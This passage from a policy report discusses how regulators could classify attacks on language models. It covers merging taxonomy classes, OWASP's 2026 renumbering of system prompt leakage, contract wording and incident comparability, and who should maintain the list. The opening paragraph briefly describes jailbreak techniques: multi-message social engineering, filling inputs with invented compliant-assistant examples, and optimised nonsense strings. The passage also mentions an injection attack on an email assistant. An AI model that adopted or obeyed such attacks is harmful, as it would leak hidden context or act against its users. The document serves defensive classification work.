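They apply this to several attacks proposed as new types. Leading a model towards a forbidden request over many messages counts as social engineering, because it relies on the model's earlier commitments. Filling the input with invented examples of an assistant complying counts as structural spoofing. An optimised string of nonsense is usually obfuscation, and the software that found it doesn't affect the label.

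Two classes should merge if either of these tests is met:

1. Models turn out to make one decision about the two parts of the text that the classes cover.
2. All the techniques in one class can be expressed in the other without changing how they work.

The first test will be hard to apply because nobody has located such decisions inside a model. One indirect approach would be to train a model to resist social engineering and see whether it also resisted scenario framing better. The second test is easier for a committee to use because its members can work through a list of techniques.

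Merging classes also complicates old statistics. In the thirteen benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, 29% of texts used social engineering and 14% used scenario framing. The share for a merged class could be anywhere from 29%, if every text with scenario framing also used social engineering, to 43%, if none did. Calculating the exact share requires the labels for individual texts, so a regulator that kept only annual totals could not do it. Splitting a class takes more work, because someone has to read the original cases again.

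### What happens to a rule when a category changes

System Prompt Leakage, LLM07 in OWASP's 2025 list, became LLM08, Hidden Context Exposure, in the 2026 list, and Misinformation is now LLM07. Invicti explains that the new entry covers anything the model receives that the user can't see, including tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. The broader scope makes sense for security, since an attacker can learn as much from a list of tools as from the system prompt.

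Suppose that in 2025 a bank signed a contract that required its supplier to report every incident in this category. The effect of the new edition depends on how the contract cited it:

| Wording in the contract | Meaning after the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| "LLM07" | On the current list, the supplier must report wrong answers and can ignore leaks |
| "System Prompt Leakage" | No current entry has this name, so the parties may disagree about whether its successor applies |
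| "LLM07:2025" | The same as before, which leaves out leaks of tool descriptions |
| "LLM07:2025 or its successor" | The supplier must now report more kinds of leak than it agreed to |

The third version is the safest, although the bank will have to amend the contract to benefit from the wider definition. Even finding the current edition can be difficult. When the iThome guide's author checked OWASP's website on 12 August 2026, the main page for the list still listed the 2025 edition as the latest. The 2026 edition was on another page, dated 3 August. Its cover had earlier been dated 4 August, but by the 12th the document listed its publication date as still to be decided. A regulator that cites an outside list should keep its own copy of the exact file.

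OWASP has also drawn a new boundary between its two lists. Help Net Security quotes the project's leaders as saying that once a model has tools, memory and effects on other systems, "the risk moves to the OWASP Agentic Top 10". Yet the 2026 entry for prompt injection covers instructions that persist in memory. The firm's email assistant has both tools and memory, so one labeller might file the payroll attack under LLM01 and another under the agentic list. If the firm switched from the first label to the second between years, its LLM01 total could fall to zero without any drop in attacks.

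Regulators can keep figures comparable by labelling the same incidents under both editions for a year. Health statisticians do this when the international classification of causes of death changes. They calculate a comparability ratio, which is the number of cases under the new definition divided by the number under the old one. For example, if a regulator finds 500 incidents of System Prompt Leakage under the 2025 definition and 800 of Hidden Context Exposure under the 2026 definition in the same set of reports, the ratio is 1.6. If it counts 1,200 incidents under the new definition the next year, that corresponds to about 750 under the old one, an increase of 50%. The estimate assumes that the mixture of incidents stays similar, which becomes less likely each year.

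According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 edition now puts its mappings to other frameworks in a single appendix that names the version of each. Later readers will at least know which edition of ATLAS or CWE a mapping refers to.

### Who should maintain a shared classification

Several kinds of organisation could do it, and each would need different safeguards:

| Maintainer | Main advantage | Main weakness | Procedure it would need |
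|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | A large community, with over 30,000 members on LinkedIn, that can revise quickly | Sponsors and contributors sell security products | Declared interests, permanent identifiers and a published voting formula |
| NIST | Experience with definitions and public comment | Its categories are broad, and it has missed a planned yearly edition | A fixed timetable and a way for foreign regulators to propose changes |
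| MITRE | Already catalogues attack techniques, software flaws and incidents | Depends heavily on US government funding | A guaranteed public copy and a plan for another body to take over |
| A European standards body | Formal role in showing compliance with EU law | Slow to revise | A short technical annex that it can update separately |
| A regulator | Can demand private incident reports and decide what the law covers | Few specialists, and authority in only one country or sector | Outside advisers and consultation before each change |
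| A research team, such as the one behind PIAtlas | Clear rules for adding and removing classes | The researchers may move to other work | A permanent host and reviewers who did not design the scheme |

The work should be divided, because no organisation in the table is well placed to do all of it. A regulator should control the few properties that create legal duties, such as whether an attack came from an outsider or changed the assistant's memory, because firms need to know who decided them and how to object. A technical body can maintain the longer list of techniques, where speed matters more and a mistake is less likely to lead to a penalty.

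MITRE looks like the strongest candidate to maintain the technical list. When it withdraws a CWE entry, it marks the entry as deprecated and doesn't reuse the number, so old reports keep their meaning. However, its dependence on one government is a drawback. In April 2025, its US contract to run the CVE programme came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it. Regulators in other countries would need the right to copy the list and maintain it themselves.

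New attacks will also appear between editions. Firms should be able to report these as "other" with a short description, and the maintainer should read those descriptions every few months. If more than, say, 5% of reports were marked "other", the maintainer could begin an early review. It would first have to check whether the reports described a new kind of attack or whether busy staff had chosen the easiest option.
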